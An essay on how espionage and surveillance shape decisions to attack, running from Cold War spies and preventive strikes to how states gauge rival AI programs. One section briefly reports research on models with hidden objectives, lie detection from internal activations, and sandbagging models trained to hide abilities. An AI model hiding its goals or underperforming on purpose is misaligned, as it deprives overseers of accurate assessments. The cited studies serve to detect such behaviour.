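In *Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance* (2024), which dates from 2011, Herman compares this to the "security dilemma", in which steps that make one state feel safer make its rival feel less safe. He allows one exception, the superpowers' agreement to let each other verify arms treaties by satellite, which reassured both without adding to the threat.

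Human spying can also damage a relationship that the spies' own government wants to protect. In 1974, West Germany discovered an East German agent in the office of its chancellor, Willy Brandt, and Brandt resigned. He had been pursuing better relations with the East, and Moscow had wanted him to stay.

Herman says spying reinforced the picture each side already had of the other, but he doesn't think it caused the Cold War's hostility. On balance, he believes intelligence helped tame the conflict. Like Wolf, he is judging his own profession, but he acknowledges far more contrary evidence than Wolf does, and he bases his view on leaders' general confidence rather than on one heroic message.

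### When good sources aren't enough

Soviet leaders often had excellent spies in the West and still misjudged it. By the late 1950s, they were in a position to know that NATO's plans were strictly defensive. But in 1959 Marshal Ivan Konev, commander of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, gave his officers a reason not to feel reassured. According to Mastny, Konev said that NATO had planned for defense because it wrongly expected the communist states to attack. Konev told his officers to plan on what he called the correct assumption, that NATO would attack because it was capitalist. Stolen documents could not have refuted this argument, just as satellite pictures could not satisfy Team B.

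Similar intelligence had a better effect in the late 1980s. East German agents obtained a draft of West Germany's defense guidelines, which showed that West German planners expected the Soviet system to last and didn't think NATO could upset the military balance. Mastny believes this made it easier for the Warsaw Pact to relax its military posture, and for East Germany's hard-line leader, Erich Honecker, to support Mikhail Gorbachev's early proposals for reducing forces in Central Europe. This is probably a better example of reassurance by spies than Rupp's message. But Gorbachev already wanted to reduce tensions, while Konev was defending a move to an offensive strategy, so reassuring intelligence seems to be most useful to leaders who already want a reason to reduce tensions.

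The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that leaders and intelligence agencies judge intentions from different evidence. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Agencies give more weight to what they can count, chiefly weapons. Herman similarly describes Western analysts inferring Soviet aims from the size of Soviet forces, then using those aims to forecast future forces. A spy's report that a rival means no harm may therefore fail to persuade an agency that sees the rival arming, or a leader who has already formed an opinion of the rival's leaders.

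Soviet leaders also suspected that their best intelligence had been planted to deceive them, and Herman notes that they often discounted secrets from the West for this reason. A source can't reassure a government that thinks the enemy controls him, even if his reports are accurate and complete.

Sometimes spies can't discover what a rival intends because the rival hasn't decided yet. When Stalin approved North Korea's attack on the South in 1950, he had spies in Western governments and believed that the United States would stay out. The United States had no plans to intervene, and even President Truman couldn't have predicted that he would. In 1962 Khrushchev knew what the Americans were able to do about missiles in Cuba, but he couldn't find out how they would respond because they only began to decide after discovering the missiles.

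Sebastian Rosato, another political scientist, generalizes this difficulty. In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), he argues that great powers can rarely be confident that their rivals are benign, because outsiders can't directly observe intentions and intentions can change. His argument is persuasive about the distant future, and would apply to a promise to use powerful AI with restraint, but it is less persuasive about whether a rival will attack in the next week. NATO had no plan to attack in November 1983, and someone with Rupp's access could have good reason to believe that. Spies, like satellites, are therefore most useful for calming fears of an imminent attack.

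Reports about intentions can also start wars. In 1967 Soviet intelligence falsely told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. Egypt prepared for war, and Israel struck first. In 1979 KGB officers in Afghanistan reported that the Americans were directing the country's leader, Hafizullah Amin. The reports were wrong, but they gave some Soviet leaders the excuse they wanted to invade.

Accurate intelligence may also keep the peace by frightening the side that receives it. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1961, a French official gave Moscow the Western allies' plans for responding if they lost access to the city. Khrushchev could learn from them that the allies had not ruled out force, including a high-altitude nuclear explosion as a warning. Mastny thinks this made Khrushchev less sure of what the West would do and helped persuade him to end the crisis. This case runs against premise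 5, because the intelligence made the rival look more dangerous.

### Do states tolerate spying because it helps them?

States punish the spies they catch, but they rarely treat spying itself as a reason for war. In *Tolerance of International Espionage* (2003), the legal scholar Christopher Baker argued that governments tolerate espionage because it lets them check whether others are keeping their agreements, which makes them more willing to cooperate. If he is right, states already accept something like the argument for letting a rival's spies in.

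An essay in Engelsberg Ideas gives this view some support. During the Cold War, intelligence officers on both sides developed informal rules about which methods were acceptable, and governments sometimes let a rival know that they were watching it. But the essay also describes how hard states work to hide from foreign observers. In the late 1970s, Soviet spies targeted American defense contractors partly to help their own country conceal its activities, which suggests that the Soviet government did not value being watched.

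Governments might tolerate spying simply because they can't stop it and want to do it themselves. That would explain why they complain, expel a few diplomats and carry on, even if they see no benefit in what their rivals learn. Baker's explanation is most convincing for treaty verification, where both sides wanted the agreement and had accepted the monitoring. It is less convincing for agents like Rupp, whom a German court sentenced to 12 years in prison in 1994, after the alliance he had spied for had dissolved.

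The Engelsberg essay itself suggests that tolerance of spies depends on politics, though it leaves the question open. Governments can regard spies as a nuisance when relations are stable, even if unfriendly, but are more likely to treat the same spies as preparation for an attack when relations are bad. A government that discovers an intruder during a crisis may therefore become more afraid just when its rival most needs the intruder's reports.

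## When has intelligence on a weapons program led to an attack, and when has the lack of it?

Governments have several times considered attacking a country that seemed to be developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but held back. It invaded Iraq with its allies in 2003. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. All of these decisions were about preventive attack, which is harder to avert with information than preemptive attack. The attackers' evidence ranged from photographs taken inside a secret building to little more than defectors' stories.

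### A Chinese bomb that Washington saw coming

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be far more dangerous in Asia. He and his advisers considered bombing its nuclear sites or sending in covert paramilitary teams, according to the National Security Archive (2001), and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan's government. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant military action.

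*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes the United States' huge effort to watch China's nuclear program. CORONA satellites photographed a test site at Lop Nor, and in August 1964 analysts correctly judged that it could be ready within about two months. But they expected a plutonium bomb and thought China wouldn't have enough material for one until after the end of the year, and on October 16 China tested a uranium bomb.

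By then, American officials had decided that they could live with a Chinese bomb. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued in studies written in 1963 and 1964 that it would change less than people feared. In one, quoted by the National Security Archive, he granted that the bomb had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. But he argued that the United States could destroy China, while China could do comparatively little in return, and that even long-range missiles wouldn't change that. He expected China to go on fighting small border wars and supporting revolutionaries. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the work, The Diplomat (2017) reports, and Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff thought it left less incentive to attack. The article's headline credits Johnson with preventing a nuclear war, which is too generous, because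 the United States had other good reasons not to attack.

Johnson set out some of those reasons in a separate April 1964 study of how the United States might destroy the facilities. He wrote that a conventional air attack would have to be fairly heavy to make China rebuild from scratch, and he judged that a strike wasn't worth the political harm and military risks. He also doubted that the United States had found every important site, so China might still test a weapon after the known ones were bombed. In *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Rostow (1964) sent the study to the White House and said he believed it reflected a broad consensus among officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the arms control agency.

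Gaps in American intelligence therefore probably helped to protect China. The United States could contemplate a first strike on the Soviet Union in 1961 because it had a short and fairly complete list of Soviet missile sites. Its list of Chinese nuclear sites in 1964 was incomplete, which made an attack less attractive. Better intelligence would have removed that objection, but not the others.

President Johnson met his top advisers on September 15, 1964, a month before China's test. They tentatively rejected an unprovoked American strike but agreed to explore "joint action" with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. When McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. Bundy later dismissed the episode as talk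 rather than serious planning. The studies show that officials did somewhat more than talk but never came close to attacking.

### Photographs from inside a Syrian reactor

Israel's discovery of a Syrian reactor is the closest of these cases to the covert access that the argument for spying relies on. In early 2007, according to later press accounts, Israeli agents copied files from a device belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was visiting Vienna. The files included dozens of photographs taken inside a building in the desert near the Euphrates. American analysts had seen the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was for, because plain walls and a roof hid the interior. The photographs showed a nearly finished reactor, similar to one that North Korea had used to make plutonium for bombs.

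Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a building in Syria. The CIA was highly confident that the building held a reactor, but it had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because it had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a warhead. Bush preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Olmert thought this would give Syria time to start the reactor, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material. Israeli planes destroyed the building on September 6, 2007.

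Without the photographs, Israel probably wouldn't have attacked when it did. Its spies turned a vague suspicion into an alarming fact, which is the opposite of what premise 5 predicts. They also showed Israel where to aim and roughly how long it could wait. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, also concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

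Bush saw the same photographs and declined to attack. A Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more than the United States, and Bush had already fought one war over weapons that turned out not to exist. Israel also risked little by striking. It needed to destroy only one building, and its public silence afterward made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. With so little at risk, Israel didn't need to be nearly as sure about the reactor as it was.

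The spying couldn't have deterred Syria from building, as transparency does in Debs and Monteiro's model, because Syria didn't know about it.

### Why Iraq let others believe it was armed

A lack of intelligence did more to bring about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors spent seven years finding and destroying Iraq's chemical weapons, missiles and nuclear equipment. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Saddam Hussein didn't let them back in. Within weeks of their departure, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the evidence that it was right helped to discredit the inspections.

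A Senate committee later found that the CIA had no spies of its own reporting on Iraq's weapons after the inspectors left. Analysts relied instead on old assumptions, ambiguous purchases and defectors. One defector, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear program.

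The inspectors returned in late November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections without finding the stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA said there was no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed some months to finish. The invasion began on March 20. Because Iraq had a long record of deception, American officials had discounted the inspectors' failure to find the stockpiles, much as their predecessors in 1960 had discounted the absence of Soviet missiles.

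Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart its nuclear program since then. Saddam wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, so he had a reason to show that he had disarmed. But he also feared Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, and wanted its leaders to think he might still have chemical weapons. He tried to satisfy the inspectors without removing Iran's doubts, betting that the Americans would either learn the truth or not act on their own doubts.

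Even an excellent spy might have made things worse. Saddam apparently waited until late 2002 to tell his senior commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, which shocked some of them. Before then, an agent among his generals could have honestly reported that Iraq had them. A spy close to Saddam himself could have reported that Iraq had none, but also that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programs once the sanctions ended, as Duelfer concluded.

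If inspectors had stayed in Iraq after 1998, American estimates would probably have been lower, and Bush would have found it harder to win support for a war. It is much less clear that he would have decided against war. His administration had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, and it went ahead while inspectors in Iraq were contradicting its estimates.

### Iran, bombed while inspectors had access

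IAEA inspectors were still working in Iran when Israel attacked on June 13, 2025. Days earlier, the agency had estimated Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at more than 400 kilograms, some of it close to weapons grade. Inspectors could measure the uranium at the sites Iran had declared but had much less insight into whether Iranian scientists were designing a bomb, so Israel and the United States relied on spies to find out.

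By March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence had reportedly detected new Iranian computer modeling and experiments with explosives and neutrons, according to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Iran then reportedly began to explore a crude bomb that it could build more quickly. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a journal article on Iran's strategy, calls this expanded research a key factor in Israel's decision to attack. Iran had hoped that its ability to build a bomb quickly would deter its enemies, but the article argues that the nuclear program invited an attack instead.

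Israel showed its allies a dossier with two newer allegations, according to The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war*. Iranian scientists had allegedly hidden some nuclear material from the IAEA and were about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force, apparently to prepare for putting a warhead on a missile. American agencies were skeptical. They believed Iran was not actively pursuing a bomb and was up to three years from being able to build one and deliver it to a target, Lillis and Cohen reported in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a nuclear weapon*.

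This was mostly a disagreement about what the evidence meant. David Albright, a physicist who advises intelligence agencies, told The Economist that Western services generally accepted most of the dossier's claims. He suggested that the Israelis might think Iran was moving somewhat faster, and might worry about whether they could "detect and act in time". If so, better evidence of Iran's activities in June might not have reassured them, because they would also have needed confidence that they could detect a later rush to build a bomb in time to stop it.

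Opportunity also mattered, because Israel had destroyed Iran's most capable air defenses in October 2024 and waiting would give Iran more time to replace them. According to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, senior Israeli officials said privately that they had decided by March 2025 to strike by June at the latest, with or without American help. Intelligence that arrived after March may have helped persuade allies, but it can't have been the original reason for the attack.

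On June 12, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. The agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### A second attack, and less access than before

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but probably not the uranium it had stored in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The strikes also ended the IAEA's access to the sites that mattered most. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities by November 2025. But Iran did not let them into any of the bombed ones, and by early March 2026 they had been unable to check its enriched uranium for more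 than eight months, according to the IAEA (2026).

On February 28, 2026, during negotiations over Iran's nuclear program, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump told members of Congress that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. American intelligence agencies had not concluded this. In written testimony quoted by Time (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. But in her spoken testimony, published as *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she said that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and was keeping inspectors out of key facilities. According to Al-Monitor (2026), she also told senators that Iran still intended to restore its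 enrichment program.

Even the gloomier version didn't support a two-week deadline. The evidence that the loss of inspections led to the second war is weak. American and Israeli officials also talked about Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups abroad, its killing of protesters and the overthrow of its government. A full inspection of the bombed sites would have addressed only their concerns about the nuclear program.

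Intelligence did influence when the attack happened. The CIA had reportedly pinpointed Khamenei's location in the days before it, and RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* says this was decisive in the decision to strike at once. American agencies had therefore supplied information that helped start the war, even though their own assessment had weakened the nuclear case for it.

The second war left inspectors with even less access. They stopped all field work in February 2026 and resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The IAEA (2026) said it had lost track of nuclear material that included 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

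On November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had still worked only at Bushehr. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

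Najafi represents a government that had concealed nuclear work for years, but its fear of inspection is easy to understand. If inspectors located the missing uranium, they could reassure Western governments that nobody was turning it into bombs, but Israel and the United States could also learn from their findings what the earlier strikes had missed. Iran therefore has a reason to keep inspectors out while it faces the threat of another attack, even though doing so gives Israel and the United States reason to fear that it is making bombs.

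In late November, Trump threatened new strikes on Iran in 2027 if nuclear talks failed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*. On December 4 he said the United States could act "very quickly, very soon", as ANI's *We can finish them off whenever we want* (2026) reported. Israel and the United States still have spies and satellites, but the attacks made it harder for everyone, including governments that opposed the attacks, to learn whether Iran is building a bomb.

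### What the cases have in common

| Decision | What the possible attacker knew, and how | What it feared | What it did | What different information would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Some key sites and that a test was near, from satellites and spy planes | A bolder China with nuclear weapons | Held back | A full list of sites would have removed one objection to a strike |
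| Iraq, 2003 | Very little after 1998, then inspectors' findings from late 2002 | Hidden chemical, biological and nuclear programs | Invaded | Continuous inspections would have weakened the case for war, but might not have stopped it |
| Syria, 2007 | The inside of the reactor, from stolen photographs | A plutonium bomb | Bombed the reactor | Without the photographs, Israel would probably not have struck when it did |
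| Iran, June 2025 | The declared uranium, from inspectors; weapons research, from spies | A dash for a bomb that it might not detect in time | Bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists | Trusted warning of a later dash might have delayed the attack |
| Iran, February 2026 | Less about the uranium, but much about Iran's leaders | Among other things, a rebuilt nuclear program | Bombed Iran and killed its supreme leader | Probably little, since American agencies already doubted the nuclear claim |

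How much a government knew poorly predicts whether it attacked. Israel attacked Syria with the best evidence of any case in the table, while the United States invaded Iraq with some of the worst. Leaders set aside reassuring reports before the wars of 2003 and 2026. In the one case of restraint, American officials knew that China would soon have a bomb. They held back because they thought that an attack might not work, that its drawbacks would be too great, and that they could manage the danger without it.

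These cases count against the simple claim that spies calm a frightened government, but they are a biased sample. A government that learns early that a suspicious factory makes fertilizer doesn't plan an attack, and historians have little reason to write about it, so reassurance may be common and leave almost no trace. The cases can show that good intelligence sometimes leads to an attack and that a lack of it sometimes helps to justify one, but not which happens more often. Five decisions, two of them about the same country, are also too few to separate the effect of information from the effects of military strength, alliances and leaders' personalities.

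None of the countries under threat had nuclear weapons at the time, so none could retaliate with them, and each faced a much stronger opponent. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, so either would risk far more by attacking the other's AI program than Israel did in Syria.

The nearest historical parallel is China a few years later. In 1969, China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting Soviet troops along their shared border. That year, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union decided not to attack, as the United States had earlier.

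## What can a state learn about a rival's AI program, and from which sources?

A government that wants to know how far a rival's AI program has come must combine several kinds of evidence, all with large gaps. Nuclear inspectors in Iran could measure enriched uranium, which limits how many bombs a country can build, but no single material limits an AI program in that way.

| Source | What it shows best | What it misses | How fast it goes out of date |
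|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | The size of large data centers | Whose work runs there, and how good it is | Within months at a growing site |
| Chip sales and smuggling cases | Roughly how much computing power a country could have | Undetected smuggling, computing rented abroad, what the chips do | Within months |
| Released models | What the public version can do | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide | As soon as the developer has something better |
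| Staff and insiders | Current work, methods and sometimes plans | Whatever the person doesn't know or gets wrong | Slowly, if the person can keep reporting |
| A covert copy of the weights | What one model can do, in detail | Its successors, the methods behind it and plans for its use | Steadily from the day of the theft |

### Buildings and power

Large AI data centers are hard to hide from satellites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI estimated the computing power of one of China's largest, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They started with the cooling equipment, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The site has three groups of nearly identical buildings, but one group had so few cooling towers that it probably didn't house powerful AI chips. The cooling units on four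 other buildings suggested room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. In some satellite images, colored ghosting around the cooling fans showed that they were turning.

The pictures couldn't show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye estimated this from Huawei's chip sales, assuming that each chip went into use four months after its sale. They concluded that the three buildings already running held about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. But even the top of that range is about 13 percent of Epoch's figure for Colossus 2, so it seems safe to conclude that Horinger is much smaller.

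A government that compared only power use would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment in operation, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates 946 megawatts at the American site. On these estimates, Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but a smaller share of its computing capacity, because the Nvidia chips in Colossus 2 do about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt.

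Pictures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger was 19,000 H100s in early March 2026, 41,000 in mid-May and 81,000 in mid-August. An analyst relying on the March picture in mid-August would have missed about three-quarters of the site's computing power. Epoch calculates that the size of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Satellite images can expose exaggerated claims about AI, as they exposed Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles. When Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data center had reached one gigawatt, a satellite image suggested that it had cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

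It is much harder to tell from the air whose work a data center is doing. SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor, so a foreign government watching it grow couldn't tell which developer was getting stronger. It also couldn't easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements of power draw might distinguish the two. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that power monitoring needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a rival is unlikely to allow.

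A state could also hide a smaller site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret seabed data center on the scale of 100,000 H100s is feasible but difficult, and that one disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be much easier to conceal, because the equipment could arrive in normal shipments. That many H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so the building's power supply might attract attention. Splitting the chips among many sites would make them harder to find, because a cluster that uses no more power than a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse has no distinctive power signature.

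But 100,000 H100s is now less than a tenth of Colossus 2. A hidden site of that size could support important research, though probably not the largest training runs.

### Chips

Sales figures help account for chips at sites that nobody has photographed. Epoch estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The Horinger site used only about 11 percent of them, so a government that closely watched only Horinger would still know little about China's total computing power.

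*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

Legal trade in American chips is a poor measure of China's chip supply. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips. Yet the week before, the US commerce secretary had told the Senate that China hadn't bought any of the chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell. Lohn thinks Beijing is promoting its own chip industry even if that causes shortages.

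Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a South China Morning Post report, puts this at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the estimate for Horinger, and images of Chinese territory wouldn't show any of it. Only if someone asks could the American allies and companies that host these chips find out who rents them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses this computing power without a rule that makes sellers identify their customers.

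### Models that anyone can use

The easiest way to find out what a rival's developers can do is to use their products. American analysts have an advantage because leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and study them.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157. The best American model had passed that level in March, so by this measure China's best published model was about four months behind.

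A released model may be more capable than it looks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that a developer's safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on use can leave testers with too few results to draw reliable conclusions. Published weights remove some of these obstacles, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cautions that Chinese open-weight models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

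Public access can also end without warning. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company shut off access for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported.

Developers don't release everything they have. When Anthropic kept an earlier version of Mythos from the public in the spring of 2026, Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal the model if it wanted to know what it could do. The argument for spying depends on this motive for theft, which is separate from wanting to catch up.

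OpenAI's work in mathematics shows how far a lab's unreleased models can exceed its public ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science.

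Before the announcement, a foreign government could have tested every model OpenAI sold without being able to measure what this one could do. From the announcement, it could learn that the model had made headway on about 9 percent of the problems. But it still couldn't test the model on anything OpenAI hadn't chosen to show, such as finding flaws in military software. Companies often want to advertise results like these, so some private abilities become public fairly quickly, but a secret military project would have no such incentive.

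The same uncertainty applies to China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers might well have very good models that they keep private, and that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. If so, China's published models show only the minimum it can do, and a government that plans for the worst can imagine almost any capability beyond that.

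### People inside

Someone who works for a frontier developer may know what it is training now, which experiments have failed and what its managers want the next model for. In 2026, a transcript of private remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains that the leak mattered because Liang gave specifics about Huawei's AI systems, DeepSeek's own computing power and how it trained its models. Satellites could not have provided these details. Analysts still had to check his claims against technical papers and supply-chain data, because a founder can be mistaken or exaggerate.

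A state can also learn from what insiders say in public. In January 2026, researchers at Chinese labs put their chances of overtaking American labs within three to five years below 20 percent, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). This could reassure an American official. But a country hiding its progress would want its researchers to say the same thing, so a more suspicious official would trust the remark much more if a spy had overheard it in private.

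Insiders usually have only partial knowledge, as Gordievsky did in 1983. An engineer at an AI company may know one team's results but nothing about another's, and is even less likely to know what the country's leaders plan to do with a finished system.

Lohn observes that China has gained from stealing blueprints, but that blueprints are of limited use without the experience needed to make a design work. Companies are now writing this experience down so that AI systems can use it, and a spy could copy it too. A rival might then learn more about where a program is heading from internal documents than from the model weights.

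### What a copy of the weights adds

If a state runs its own copy of a model, the developer can't limit how the state uses it, watch the state's tests, or close its account. The state can also examine the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer, while an outside user sees only the answer.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which teams audited a model with a hidden objective. A team with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, and a team that could only use the model from outside did not. This suggests that a state with a stolen copy of a rival's model might notice things that customers would miss. But the successful team also had the training data, which a thief might not have, so the experiment doesn't show what the weights alone would reveal.

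In one test of how much inside access helps, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish lies from honest answers by four large language models. Giving the networks data from one layer of a model's internal calculations greatly improved detection, while adding deeper layers helped little. More access didn't always help the networks detect kinds of lies that weren't in their training data.

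In another test, on much smaller models, inside access was decisive for detecting that a developer had replaced the real response with a false one. A government that tests a rival's model over the internet has to trust that the developer is giving it the same model as everyone else, which it can avoid by running its own copy.

A state that has a rival model's weights can also train the model further. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that further training reliably brought out abilities that its test models had been trained to hide, while prompting alone did not.

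More thorough testing of a stolen model mostly reveals abilities that weaker testing missed, so it tends to raise a government's estimate of what the model can do. The government may still end up less afraid, because before the theft it may have imagined a system that could disable its nuclear forces, and tests might show that the model is far from able to do that. Covert access to weights is therefore most reassuring to a government that had greatly overestimated what its rival has built.

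#### What the weights leave out

A model's weights don't show whether its developer is already training a better one. A spy who stole only the current model would not know if the developer was weeks from finishing its successor.

Access to the model also reveals little about the methods that produced it. *Expanding External Access* classes full access to a model's internal calculations as the deepest kind of model access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts source code, training data and the developer's own test results in a separate category. Lohn likewise lists algorithms and the unwritten skills of training as separate targets for theft. A state needs to know about these methods to judge a rival's future, because a developer that has found a much more efficient way to train models may soon pull ahead even if its current model is ordinary.

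A government also can't tell from a copy of the weights how much computing power the rival has to run the model. A developer with enough chips to run a million copies could do far more than one with enough for a thousand. The government would have to combine what it learned from the copy with satellite pictures and chip estimates, which have the weaknesses already described.

Finally, the weights don't show what the rival's leaders intend. They might contain a hint, for example if the developer had trained the model specifically to plan military operations, but most frontier models are general-purpose and could be used as easily for hospital accounting as for cyberattacks. A stolen model would therefore help a frightened government about as little as the spy in the earlier example, who could predict a program's success but not how the rival would use it.

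#### How fast a copy goes out of date

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a state that judged the frontier by a copy of the best model would underestimate it by 3.5 points after three months, 7 after six months and 14 after a year. Seven points is roughly the difference between the best model of December 2025, which scored 155, and the best of June 2026, which scored 162.

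A government that knew the trend could correct for the age of its copy by adding the points the trend implies were gained since, as long as progress stayed steady. The correction fails when progress speeds up, which is when the government most needs an accurate estimate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in June 2026. If the trend had held, the best model five months later would have been about 6 points ahead of it. The Epoch Brief reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, more than 11 points ahead. A government that had a copy of the June model and relied on the trend would have estimated only about half of the real gap.

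The advantage of stealing an unreleased model also fades. Suppose a developer improves its models steadily and releases each one four months after finishing it. A spy who copies the newest internal model will know more than the developer's customers for only about four months, until that model is released. To stay ahead, the spy would have to keep stealing new models and risk discovery each time.

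### Arnold's critique and the replies

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China probably can't observe each other's AI progress well enough to act on it safely. He was criticizing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. But most of his objections apply to any arrangement that depends on rivals knowing each other's progress.

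His central objection is that governments watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and data centers are relatively easy to track, but better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took considerably less money to develop than American models had. DeepSeek attributed this partly to advances in algorithms, which counting its data centers would not have revealed.

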